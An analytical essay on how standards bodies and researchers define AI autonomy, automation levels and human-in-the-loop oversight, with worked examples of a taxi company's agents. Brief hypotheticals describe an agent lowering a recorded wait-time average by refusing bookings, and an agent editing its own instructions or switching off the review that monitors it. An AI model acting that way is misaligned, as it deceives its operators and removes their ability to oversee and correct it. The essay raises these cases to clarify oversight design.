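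That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the goal is fixed. A developer could give a system its first goal and leave it able to adopt another, just as parents can choose a child's first school without determining the child's career. The words "human-defined" don't settle the question either. They might exclude a system that adopted its own goal from the category of AI systems, but then AI systems would have fixed goals only because of how SC 42 uses the term, which doesn't establish what the machine can do.

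The argument therefore depends on the claim that no deployed system can change its goal or domain without supervision. The claim is plausible for the taxi, because engineers can inspect the software that accepts destinations and keeps the car within its service area. It is less obvious for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own actions and tools.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and evaluate agents, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, citing a 2025 paper. This is weaker evidence than it seems that no agent can yet change its goal. In the survey, "fully autonomous" means the top of a graded scale, where a system performs every task without oversight. An agent could be well below that level and still be able to change its goal.

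### Agents that set their own sub-goals

Suppose the taxi company asks an AI agent to shorten the waits at the central station. The agent retrieves the trip records, finds that the longest waits are on Friday evenings, writes a new dispatch schedule and tests it in a simulation. The agent itself set the aims of looking at Fridays and writing a schedule. If those aims count as goals, it seems to meet the ISO/IEC definition of autonomy.

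ISO/IEC defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts "to achieve its goals". The goals are the agent's, and the definition does not require a person to have set them. However, the entity is "automated", a term SC 42 distinguishes from "autonomous". Developers' definitions are similarly mixed. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", so the agent acts for somebody else. They also quote Anthropic's definition, in which language models direct their own processes and control the method, or "how they accomplish tasks".

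The other definitions in ISO/IEC 22989 suggest that a sub-goal is not a goal in the relevant sense. The standard defines planning as computational processes that compose a workflow out of actions, "aiming at reaching a specified goal", and a task as an action required to achieve a specific goal. By these definitions, the agent was planning when it decided to write a schedule, and the goal of shorter waits stayed the same. The OECD makes a similar distinction when it writes that some systems develop "implicit sub-objectives".

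There is also a practical reason to exclude sub-goals. A satellite navigation device sets a sub-goal when it directs a driver to a bridge to reach an address on the other side. A chess program does the same when it gives up a pawn to open a line of attack. If setting sub-goals made a system autonomous, the definition would cover decades-old software and no longer separate autonomy from automation.

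But a sub-goal may come to replace the original goal. Suppose the company judges the agent by the average wait recorded in the app, and the agent lowers the average by refusing bookings at busy times. One could say that the agent has replaced the goal of serving passengers with the goal of lowering the average, or equally that lowering the average was its goal from the start and the company chose a bad measure. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the agent counts as autonomous only on the first interpretation, because only that one involves a change of goal.

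It may be impossible to tell whether a system has changed its goal. The OECD distinguishes objectives that a developer encodes directly, objectives implicit in human-written rules, objectives implicit in training data, and objectives not fully known in advance. Its example of objectives implicit in training data is large language models, on which many agents now depend. The engineer of such a model "may not know what objectives are implicit", and an observer who doesn't know the original goal cannot establish that the system has changed it. Similarly, when a recommender system learns its users' preferences during use, one person may call this a change of goal and another a better understanding of the same goal.

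A more workable test would be to withdraw the original instruction. If the company tells the agent to forget about waiting times and the agent keeps working on the Friday schedule, the schedule has become a goal in its own right; if the agent stops, the schedule was only a means. SC 42's definition includes no such test, but this one would exclude the navigation device and include the cases that probably worried the committee.

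Autonomy is even harder to determine when one agent directs another. The OECD recognises that some AI systems set objectives for other systems. For example, the taxi company's agent might give a second agent the sole goal of analysing Friday evenings. Considered alone, the second agent is not autonomous, because its goal came from outside. If the company treats the two agents as one system, however, the change of goal happened inside that system. Whether there is an autonomous system therefore depends partly on where the company draws the system's boundary, which the ISO/IEC definition of autonomy does not specify.

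### Able or permitted

The words "capable of" in the 2022 definition are also ambiguous. They could mean that the system is technically able to change its goal, or that its operator permits it to.

The definition's wording suggests that autonomy depends on what a system is able to do rather than what it is permitted to do. ISO and IEC's drafting rules distinguish capability ("can") from permission ("may"), and the definition describes a characteristic of the system, whereas permission depends on the organisation that runs it. When ISO/IEC mean permission, they say so, as in TS 8200's warning of unwanted consequences if an AI system is "permitted" to act without any external intervention, control or oversight.

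Suppose the taxi company's agent can edit the file that contains its instructions, but company policy forbids it. If the policy is the only barrier, the agent is able to change its goal. It may already be autonomous on the ability reading, even if it never edits the file. On the permission reading, it is not autonomous but would become so if the company relaxed its policy, without any change to the software.

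Monitoring makes it harder to apply the reading that defines autonomy by what a system is able to do. If staff review every edit to the file that holds an agent's instructions, the agent cannot change them without oversight, so it is not autonomous as long as the review works. If the agent could also switch off the review, the presence of reviewers would be weak evidence that it is not autonomous. An assessor would need to find out what the agent could do if it tried, which takes much more work than reading the company's policy.

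This is the main weakness in the argument that no deployed system is autonomous. The most familiar evidence for that argument is that companies do not let their systems choose their own goals. But that evidence is about what systems are allowed to do, while the definition is most naturally read as being about what they can do. The argument works for the taxi, whose limits engineers can check, but remains unproven for general-purpose agents with wide access to the computers they run on.

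A company could make it much harder for an agent to replace its instructions. It could store them where the agent cannot write to them, and have a separate program reject any action outside the assigned task. The agent might still misunderstand the instructions.

### Autonomy in several dimensions

Much of the difficulty in defining autonomy comes from using one word for several abilities. A system can act without people, learn after deployment, form its own goals and pursue them for a long time, and it may have any of these abilities without the others. The OECD separated two of them in 2023, when it added "adaptiveness" alongside autonomy in its definition of an AI system. A speech recogniser that adjusts to its user's voice is adaptive, but it does little on its own. The OECD points out that adaptiveness is a particular concern for regulators because a system that changes after deployment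 can invalidate the assurances its developer gave beforehand.

Lassiter and Bent go further. Building on earlier work by Bent, they describe how far a system resembles an agent, which they call its "agenticness", along five dimensions:

- environmental interaction, or how well the system perceives and affects its surroundings;
- learning and adaptation;
- autonomy, or the capacity to operate without external guidance;
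- goal-directed behaviour, or the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives;
- temporal coherence, or consistency of memory, context and intent over time.

Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is autonomous only if it can, without supervision, change its goal or its intended domain of use. The survey separates forming goals from working without guidance, so the driverless taxi can score high on autonomy and lower on forming goals. An agent that proposed its own projects but waited for approval before each step would show the opposite pattern.

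The survey also covers finer measures of goal-directed behaviour. Chiappetta and Mahari's test, for example, scores a system from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. A system scores 2 for volition if it starts a simple subplan unprompted, and 3 if it launches multi-step plans independently. This scale suits the taxi company's agent better than a yes-or-no question about whether a sub-goal is a goal. However, the purpose score rises when a system keeps its goal despite distractions, so a system that readily changed goals might be autonomous by the ISO/IEC definition and still score low for purpose.

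The researchers in the survey disagree about what to measure when assessing autonomy. Some grade the tasks an agent can perform, some its role in relation to the user, and some the user's role in relation to the agent. Feng and colleagues, who take the last approach, argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every purchase, or let a weak one buy things without asking. If they are right, a test of an agent's performance cannot measure its autonomy.

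One simple measure in the survey is the human intervention rate, the share of runs in which a supervisor has to approve, reverse or correct something. If staff step in during 14 of an agent's 200 runs, the rate is 7%. The rate roughly quantifies the OECD's idea of autonomy as action without human involvement, but it is easy to misread because it also falls when staff stop paying attention.

The standards have not yet replaced the single word with profiles of this kind. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, is working on a vocabulary for AI agents in communication networks because several of its drafts use the terms inconsistently. The document, *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks*, has a target date in the third quarter of 2027.

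## Levels of automation

SC 42 treats autonomy as all-or-nothing but recognises degrees of automation. Its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, sets out seven levels, from a system that a person operates entirely to one that can change its own goal. The standard's free preview omits the table of levels, but *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists the six below autonomy, and the standard's definition of autonomy provides the seventh.

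### The ISO/IEC ladder

The wording of the levels is clearer about who acts than about who watches or takes over, so some of the entries below are inferences and a few remain undetermined.

| Level | Who acts | Who watches | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | The operator | The operator | The operator is already in charge |
| Assistance | The operator, with help from the system | The operator | The operator is already in charge |
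| Partial automation | The system in some sub-functions, an external agent in the rest | The external agent, who keeps control | The external agent |
| Conditional automation | The system, over a sustained period | Unspecified | An external agent, who stands ready |
| High automation | The system, in parts of its mission | Unspecified | Nobody needs to in those parts |
| Full automation | The system, in its whole mission | Unspecified | Nobody needs to |
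| Autonomy | The system, which can also change its goal or domain of use | Nobody needs to | Nobody needs to |

A forklift truck could be at any of these levels. With no automation, a driver does everything. An assisted truck beeps when the forks come close to a shelf, and a partly automated one keeps its load level while the driver steers. At the conditional level, the truck drives itself around the warehouse while a worker stands by to take over. A highly automated truck moves pallets between shelves by itself, but people still load the lorries. A fully automated one does both jobs. An autonomous truck could switch from moving pallets to patrolling the building without anyone's involvement.

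The order of the middle levels is debatable because the scale combines how much a system does with how little help it needs, and one can increase without the other. A truck that moves pallets and loads lorries with a worker on standby has only conditional automation. A truck that shuttles along a single aisle with nobody on standby has high automation, although it does much less of the work.

Gipiškis and colleagues point out that the level of automation does not depend on the kind of supervisor, so the "external agent" at the partial and conditional levels could be a human, a weaker but reliable AI system or a rule-based program. A truck with a monitoring program on standby could therefore have conditional automation in an empty warehouse.

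### The driving levels behind it

The ISO/IEC levels closely resemble those for road vehicles in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The names from "assistance" to "full automation" are almost the same and appear in the same order. SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, publishes the taxonomy as J3016, and ISO publishes a technically equivalent version as PAS 22736. SAE first issued its levels in 2014, largely adopting those of the German Federal Highway Research Institute but adding full automation at the top. ISO's catalogue lists the 2021 edition as due for revision.

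J3016 defines the driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The definition excludes choosing the destination and the time of travel. The level of automation depends on how much of this task the system performs, who deals with failures, and whether the system works only under certain conditions.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
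|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
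| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. A person or the system must either keep driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, for instance on the hard shoulder. At Level 3, the system prompts the user to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. At Level 4, it can bring the car to a safe stop even if the user is asleep.

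The operating domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the feature, such as road types, weather, lighting and geographical area. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their operating domain. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could, so it may still stop for a flood or a white-out.

### What SC 42 lost by generalising

SC 42 needed levels of automation that could apply to every kind of AI system, including those that translate text or approve loans, so it could not keep a definition that involved steering. It replaced the driving task with a "mission", but the company that owns the system can define that mission as broadly or narrowly as it likes.

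A driverless taxi that operates only on mapped streets and in tested weather is at SAE Level 4, because its domain is limited. On the ISO/IEC scale, it has full automation if its mission is to carry passengers on those streets, but only high automation if its mission is to carry them anywhere in the country. Under J3016, calling a vehicle that is confined to one city centre "fully automated" is "incorrect and should be avoided".

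The ISO/IEC wording for conditional automation, "sustained and specific performance", seems to have lost its reference to the operating domain in editing. SAE defines Level 3 as "sustained and ODD-specific performance" of the driving task, where ODD stands for operational design domain. Without "ODD", it is unclear what the performance is specific to.

The fallback has also become vaguer. At the conditional level, an external agent must be ready to take over "when necessary", but the wording does not specify who decides this, how much warning the agent gets, or what happens if the agent fails to respond. At the high level, SC 42 dropped the fallback, although in SAE's scheme the system's ability to perform it is the main difference between Levels 3 and 4.

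*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the SAE levels of driving automation to the software that runs an organisation. It replaces road conditions with a policy's domain of validity, and the stop on the hard shoulder with a rollback to a stable earlier state. The parallel is useful but imperfect, because restoring last week's version of a billing program repairs the program but doesn't return the money that customers have already overpaid.

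### The word "autonomous"

SAE lists "autonomous" among terms to avoid. J3016 gives several reasons:

- Researchers in robotics and AI originally used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions. Other people then stretched it until it meant the same as "automated".
- It obscures whether a vehicle relies on outside help. A car that needs data from other vehicles or a control centre for important functions is better described as "cooperative".
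- Usage is inconsistent. Some people reserve the word for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some US state laws have used it for roughly Level 3 and above.
- In law, autonomy means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

The legal point resembles SC 42's reason for making autonomy its highest level, above full automation. SAE has no such level. A car that chose its own destinations for its own purposes would fall outside SAE's scheme, because the driving task excludes choosing a destination. When a taxi fleet's software selects destinations, SAE regards it as doing so for purposes set by the fleet's dispatcher.

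Engineers of earth-moving machinery have kept both "automation" and "autonomy". The standard for these machines, ISO 7334, contains no requirements, and BSI's *Earth moving machinery vocabulary and taxonomy for automation and autonomy* has the same scope. The published summary does not explain how the two words differ, but they share a taxonomy and the abbreviation LAA, which suggests that autonomy in this sector is a matter of degree, as it is for the OECD. If so, an excavator could have a level of autonomy under ISO 7334 and none under ISO/IEC 22989.

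### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to any scale of automation levels is that a single level does not show which functions are automated. This objection goes back to research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and that Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four stages that a machine can take over to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision.

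Suppose a hospital has a program that highlights possible tumours on scans and a pump that delivers whatever dose a doctor enters. The program automates analysis and the pump automates action, but both could count as partial automation on the ISO/IEC scale, since each performs some sub-functions while a doctor remains in control. The doctor has to guard against different errors, however, because the program may miss a tumour and the pump may deliver a dose other than the one on the screen.

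A single automation level is less informative for a machine with many uses. TRL's *Connected Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework V1.1a*, which sets out levels for construction machinery, contrasts a compactor with an excavator. The compactor has one tightly defined job and is fairly easy to automate. Manufacturers will probably automate the excavator one function at a time, so a site manager would learn little from a single level for the whole machine.

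This objection applies less to SAE's scheme than to SC 42's. Because SAE defined the driving task first, anyone who knows that a feature is at Level 2 also knows that it steers and controls speed, and that the driver must watch the road. Only Level 1 is ambiguous, since it covers help with either steering or speed. SAE acknowledges that, for simplicity, it combined two independent questions, who does what and under which conditions, into one set of levels. Its remedy is to state the operating domain along with the level, and SC 42's scheme has no equivalent.

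Giving a whole product a level is also misleading, because the same car may offer cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4. SAE agrees, and the ISO version of its taxonomy applies the level only to the feature engaged at the time. A seller who advertises a "Level 4 car" because its valet parking is Level 4 is misusing the scheme. The ISO/IEC scale refers to "the system", which makes this mistake easier.

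People may also mistake a higher level for a better or safer product. SAE says the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they are names for different arrangements and imply no ranking in merit or sophistication. In SAE's example, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that can handle mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

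Calling the levels "nominal" is an overstatement, though, because each level from Level 2 upwards gives the system more to do or removes a restriction, and SAE itself describes a "step-wise progression" through them. The levels rank how much of the driving the system takes on, not how well it drives. A buyer could easily miss this distinction because the levels are numbered from 0 to 5.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level. According to J3016, no complete set of tests could establish the level, because it reflects what the designers intended. For example, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. A prototype that its designers intend for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises the entire drive.

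SAE defends its document as a vocabulary that imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about safety. Users can learn from the level what role they are supposed to play. This works well enough for an owner's manual but is less helpful to a regulator who wants to know what happens on the road. Researchers who study AI agents have since looked for levels that an outsider can check.

### A coding agent on the ISO/IEC ladder

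Suppose the taxi company uses an AI agent to fix faults in its booking app. The agent takes a report from a queue, writes a correction, tests it and, if the tests pass, releases the new version to customers. It needs an engineer's approval only for changes to the payment code. If errors increase after a release, the agent restores the previous version. Engineers can read its log and switch it off, but nobody watches it work.

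High automation fits this agent best, because it performs part of its mission, the ordinary repairs, without intervention. If the company defines the mission as repairs outside the payment code, the same agent has full automation. It is not autonomous as long as it cannot change its goal or domain of use unsupervised.

Conditional automation fits coding agents less well than it first appears to. An engineer is available, but approving a change isn't the same as taking over the work, and none of the ISO/IEC levels mentions approval. The levels derive from driving, where there was little need for an approval step because a driver can't approve each turn of the wheel in traffic. A coding agent can pause until an engineer approves a change, and requiring approval is one of the main ways companies control these agents.

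### Schemes made for agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their five levels on the user's role:

- **L1, operator.** The user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- **L2, collaborator.** Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any point.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent leads but consults the user about preferences and expertise.
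- **L4, approver.** The agent involves the user only for consequential actions or when it is stuck.
- **L5, observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other influence.

The taxi company's agent is at L4 because it presents a finished change to the payment code for the engineer to accept or reject. At L3, it would discuss how to repair the code before starting. Judging by public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025, the researchers put the coding agents Devin and SWE-agent at L4, and GitHub's Copilot agent and Replit's agent at L3.

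The level is a design choice separate from capability, so the company could move the agent to L1 by making it wait for instructions, without changing the model or tools. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent. If the company had a second agent approve payment changes, the first would stay at L4 with no human approver. The external agent on the ISO/IEC scale need not be human either.

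The *AAM/5C Model* ranks the agent lower, at Level 3 ("conditional"), because it refers payment changes to an engineer. Systems at this level carry out acts of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision and escalate anything outside their domain. Systems at Level 4 also perform highly critical acts. Another scheme rates the same agent "high", although both schemes take their level names from SAE.

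*Soei* (2026) proposes levels for coding agents, from L0 to L4, that an agent earns and can lose. The taxi company's agent already behaves as if at L4, "unattended delivery", where agents merge and release code within a policy that people have set. But L4 requires a signed record of where each piece of software came from, a ledger that allows others to replay the work, and automatic demotion if performance declines. The company has only a log, so under this scheme it should not let the agent release anything unattended until it has the rest. The agent could also lose its level if a new version of the underlying model made its results worse.

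Other schemes give less detail. *Autonomy*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, builds on the SAE and ISO definitions and has six levels, from "manual" to "machine only". The second highest, "human supervisor", seems the closest match. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) pairs each of its levels with an SAE level. It compares code autocompletion to cruise control, and tools that write a whole block of code from a description to SAE Level 2. An agent that also tests and releases its code is above Level 2.

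In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate an agent on five attributes instead of assigning it a single level. They rate each attribute as lower, middle or higher in autonomy by reading the code that runs the agent, without starting the agent. Two attributes concern impact: the actions available to the agent and the environment in which it operates. The other three concern oversight: how the developer limits the agent's interactions, whether the agent consults a human, and whether people can see what it is doing.

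The taxi company's agent would get the highest rating for actions, because it can run any code it writes. If it works inside a container, which shields the host computer from the agent, its environment gets a middle rating. Its log also gets a middle rating. The rating for human involvement depends on where the company put the approval step. In AutoGen, the software framework in the study, a setting determines whether an agent waits for human input always, only at the end, or never. If the payment check is part of the company's release system instead, the agent's own setting may be "never", and an inspector who reads only that code will give it the highest autonomy rating. An inspector could also rate an agent's autonomy too low, because an agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply.

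| Scheme | What determines the result | Result for the coding agent | If the company drops the payment approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | How much of the mission needs no intervention | High, or full if the mission excludes payments | Full |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L4 of L1–L5 | L5, if engineers keep only the log and the off switch |
| *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* | How critical the unsupervised acts are | Level 3 of 0–4 | Level 4, if the acts are reversible |
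| *Soei* | The evidence behind the permission | Below L4 until the evidence is complete | No change |
| Cihon and colleagues | Five attributes in the code | Higher for actions, middle for environment and log | Higher for human involvement, if it was not already |

These results differ mainly because the schemes measure different things. An engineer who asks how autonomous an agent is might want to know how much work it saves, how much damage it could do or whether it has proved reliable, and no single number can measure all three.

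### Checking a level

Code inspection is cheap and safe, but the early results are mixed. Cihon and colleagues had three researchers rate ten AutoGen applications. Eight received the highest autonomy rating for actions, and seven received it for lack of human consultation. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools, which are hard to assess from the framework's settings. The study also does not resolve whether an agent that asks for approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several tools.

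Feng and colleagues object that code alone doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact. They propose running the agent on a set of tasks, at first with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at L5. Otherwise a user gradually becomes more involved until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level.

This test would detect the payment approval wherever the company had put it, provided that some of the tasks involved payments. But it partly undoes the separation of autonomy from capability. An agent that never consults anyone and often fails would need a lot of help to reach the success rate, so it could be rated L2, while a more competent agent with the same design would be rated L5. The less competent agent acts just as independently and is probably more dangerous.

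If the test can be improved, the researchers would like outside bodies, such as government institutes or non-profit evaluators, to issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The driving levels also linked each level to its operating conditions, but SC 42 dropped that link when it adapted them. If the taxi company gave its agent a new tool that edits the customer database, the agent's L4 certificate would lapse until the issuer re-examined the agent.

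## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Levels of automation describe how much of the work a system does. The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's position while the system works. They cover approval, which the ISO/IEC levels leave out, and are easier to remember than a seven-step scale. But people often use them to mean different things, and the same person can have different positions under two official documents.

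### Where the loop comes from

The loop is a concept from control engineering. A thermostat senses the temperature of a room, decides whether it is below the setting, and switches the heating on or off. It then senses the temperature again, so the result of each action feeds into the next decision. Engineers call this a closed loop. A toaster on a timer runs in an open loop because it never checks the bread. TS 8200, the ISO/IEC specification on controllability, includes a subclause on closed-loop and open-loop systems (ISO/IEC, 2024).

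A person can perform any of the three steps. Someone who reads a thermometer and flips the heating switch is in the loop in the original sense, because the loop doesn't run without them. If a thermostat takes over and the person only checks it now and then, the loop runs without them, although they can still turn it off.

The debate on weapons made the terms familiar outside engineering. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) divided robotic weapons into those that select targets and fire only on a human command, those that do so under an operator who can override them, and those that act without human input. The important act in that debate was easy to identify because the dispute was about the decision to use force. It is harder to identify in a bank or a hospital, where a score may be followed by a recommendation, a decision and a letter, and this difficulty caused much of the later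 confusion.

### Competing definitions

The fullest OECD account is in a framework for classifying AI systems, which OECD (2022) designed for policymakers. It has four degrees of "action autonomy", adapted from a typology that Endsley developed for aviation in 1987:

- **No-action autonomy ("human support").** The system cannot act on its output. A person uses or disregards it.
- **Low-action autonomy ("human-in-the-loop").** The system acts if the person agrees.
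- **Medium-action autonomy ("human-on-the-loop").** The system acts unless the person vetoes.
- **High-action autonomy ("human-out-of-the-loop").** The system acts without human involvement.

The EU's expert group had already defined three arrangements in guidelines that the European Commission published in 2019: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. It had no term for a human out of the loop. Under human-in-command, a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

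Later writers adapted these terms. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, uses the three European terms in its guide to the EU AI Act's article on human oversight. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) applies four terms to robots and other AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids.

| Source | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop | In command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
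| OECD | The system acts only if a person agrees | The system acts unless a person vetoes | The system acts without human involvement | Not used |
| EU expert group | A person can intervene in every decision cycle | A person can intervene during design and monitors operation | Not used | A person oversees the whole activity and decides when and how to use the system |
| AESIA | A person intervenes before each action | A person can reverse an action afterwards | Not used | A person is ultimately responsible and makes the critical decisions |
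| Sharma and Pursiainen | The system cannot proceed without approval | A supervisor can interrupt or override the system | The system runs without routine human intervention, within preset limits | People set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation |

The definitions can classify the same arrangement differently. Suppose a bank's software sends out loan decisions on its own, and staff review the results each month and adjust the design if something looks wrong. These staff are on the loop under the expert group's definition, because they monitor the system and can intervene in its design, but out of the loop under the OECD definition, because they cannot veto a decision before it goes out.

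The expert group defined a person as "in the loop" if they can step in at every decision, whereas the OECD uses the term when the system must wait for a person before acting. An operator who can step in at every decision but usually lets the system carry on is therefore in the loop for the expert group and on the loop for the OECD.

The meaning of "in command" also varies. AESIA wants someone in command of every system, whatever the arrangement for individual actions. Sharma and Pursiainen treat it as one of four modes and recommend it mainly for crises and disaster recovery, when people have to make political and ethical trade-offs. AESIA's usage seems more helpful, because somebody has to choose a system's goals and limits outside crises too. In this sense, being in command is the authority to decide who has a position in the loop, rather than a position in it. For example, a hospital's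 medical director can be in command of a diagnostic tool without looking at any scans.

In machine learning, a "human in the loop" can also mean someone who labels data or corrects a model's answers during training. The OECD notes that a user who approves or rejects a system's outputs may be training it at the same time.

### The terms in ISO/IEC documents

Clause 9.4.2 of TR 24028, the 2020 report on trustworthiness from SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, is titled "Human-in-the-loop control points". The free preview stops before that clause. The definitions at the start of the report include "control" but not "human in the loop".

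HITRUST, an American body that certifies information security, uses the clause in a way that suggests a loose meaning. It cites the clause as one of several sources for a requirement on the design of AI applications. Operators must be able to evaluate a model's outputs before relying on them, and to intervene in actions the model initiates, such as sending emails, "if deemed necessary". An application could meet this requirement by sending every email without waiting for approval unless an operator stopped it, which the OECD would call on the loop.

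The draft ISO/IEC 42105 may make the terminology more consistent. In its scope, the draft describes human oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems, which is broad enough to include both a person who approves every action and one who only watches. The draft extends TS 8200, so it probably relies more on that document's terms for controllers and control points than on positions in a loop. The draft European standard on human oversight, whose German comment period closed on 7 October 2026, is meant to supply both terminology and requirements.

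### Whether people can apply the OECD levels

The OECD tested its framework in June 2021 by asking people to classify seven AI systems. Of more than 850 responses, 151 were complete. Agreement on autonomy was poor. The questions about a system's level of autonomy and about human involvement each had three possible answers. On average, 56% of the answers about autonomy were the same, as were 58% of those about human involvement. The 28 people who classified AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, mostly agreed, but no more than half of the 26 respondents for the credit-scoring system chose the same answer on autonomy.

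The OECD warned that many of the criteria that had produced inconsistent answers should be used only "where objective and consistent information is available". It gave this warning for dataset size, which had 59% agreement, but not for autonomy, which had 56%.

The OECD's experts also had trouble rating the credit-scoring system. In the framework, they rated its action autonomy "low", which puts the bank employee in the loop. The OECD's launch slides, *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), rate it "medium (human on-the-loop)". Either rating could be right, depending on the bank. If the employee must agree before the bank refuses a loan, the rating is low, and if refusals go out unless the employee objects, it is medium. If the software only displays a number and the employee decides, the system has no action autonomy.

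Both documents rate the autonomy of GPT-3, a text generator from 2020, as "low". The slides explain that a person has to act to use the text. But an article on the OECD website, which sums up the levels as questions, uses "none" for systems that require human action and "low" for those that require human agreement. The mismatch may have arisen because the survey offered only three answers on autonomy, whereas the final framework has four levels.

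### What happens if the person does nothing

The OECD levels suggest a simple test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the action doesn't take effect, the person is in the loop. If it goes ahead but the person could have stopped it, the person is on the loop. If it goes ahead and nobody could have stopped it, people are out of the loop. By this test, the OECD's "human support" level is also in the loop, because the system's advice has no effect unless someone acts on it. Support differs from approval in that the person, rather than the system, carries out the action.

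The test works only for a specified action. In a driverless taxi, nobody approves the steering, but the car doesn't set off until a passenger requests a trip. The passenger is therefore in the loop for the trip and out of the loop for the steering. The control room staff are on the loop because they can order the car to pull over. Describing the whole taxi as "human on the loop" would leave out both facts about the passenger.

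Reversing an action after the event is harder to classify. AESIA counts it as being on the loop, but the action has already taken effect, so under the test nobody had a chance to stop it. How much this matters depends on the action. A public office can usually pay a family the missing part of a benefit a week late, though the family may have gone short in the meantime. Nobody can take back a dose of insulin, and AESIA, which uses an insulin pump as an example, wants a doctor to validate each dose beforehand. It also advises against on-the-loop arrangements for high-risk systems in general, because these systems' effects on people's rights may be difficult to reverse.

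A triage nurse shows why the test is useful. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, list the prediction of patients' risk in emergency rooms among the public-sector uses of AI. Suppose that software assigns each arriving patient a category of urgency, and that a nurse reviews the categories and can override them. "On the loop" sounds like the natural label, since reviewing and overriding are what supervisors do. But the description fits at least three arrangements:

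| Arrangement | If the nurse does nothing | Her position |
|---|---|---|
| The software suggests a category and she enters one herself | The patient has no category | In the loop (OECD: human support) |
| The software's category applies once she confirms it | The patient has no category | In the loop |
| The software puts the patient in the queue at once and she can move them | The software's category applies | On the loop |

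Keeping a human in the loop isn't always safer for patients. If the nurse is busy with a cardiac arrest, the patients waiting for her confirmation remain unsorted, and one of them may be having a stroke. A hospital might therefore let the software's category take effect if she doesn't respond within five minutes. This is sensible, but it puts the nurse on the loop, because the category no longer requires her confirmation. A document that still described her as "in the loop" would be most misleading on the busiest nights, when most categories take effect without a response from her.

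### Loop positions and the ISO/IEC levels

The loop positions do not match the ISO/IEC levels of automation well, although both seem to run from more human involvement to less.

| Position | Closest ISO/IEC level | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop, with the person acting on advice | Assistance | Partial: an assisting system may also act, for instance by correcting the steering |
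| In the loop, with the person approving | None | No clean match: no level describes a system that proposes an action and waits |
| On the loop | Partial or conditional automation | Partial: an external agent can take over, but need not be human, and at the conditional level need not be watching |
| Out of the loop | High automation, for parts of the mission, or full automation | Partial: nobody needs to intervene, but somebody may still be able to |
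| In command | None | No clean match: compatible with every level except autonomy |

A system's ISO/IEC automation level depends on what it needs from people, while its loop position depends on what people can do to it. A fully automated taxi needs no help on its mapped streets, but the control room can still stop it, so a fully automated system can have a human on the loop. An ISO/IEC level also does not guarantee that any human is involved, since the external agent can be a program.

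Only the highest level of the ISO/IEC scale, autonomy, excludes a person in command. A system is not autonomous in this sense if someone decides when and how it operates and can enforce that decision.

### Seventy-two seconds

A person in the loop may not have enough time to review each decision. For example, a benefits caseworker who must approve 400 assessments in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, or 63 seconds if lunch and breaks take an hour.

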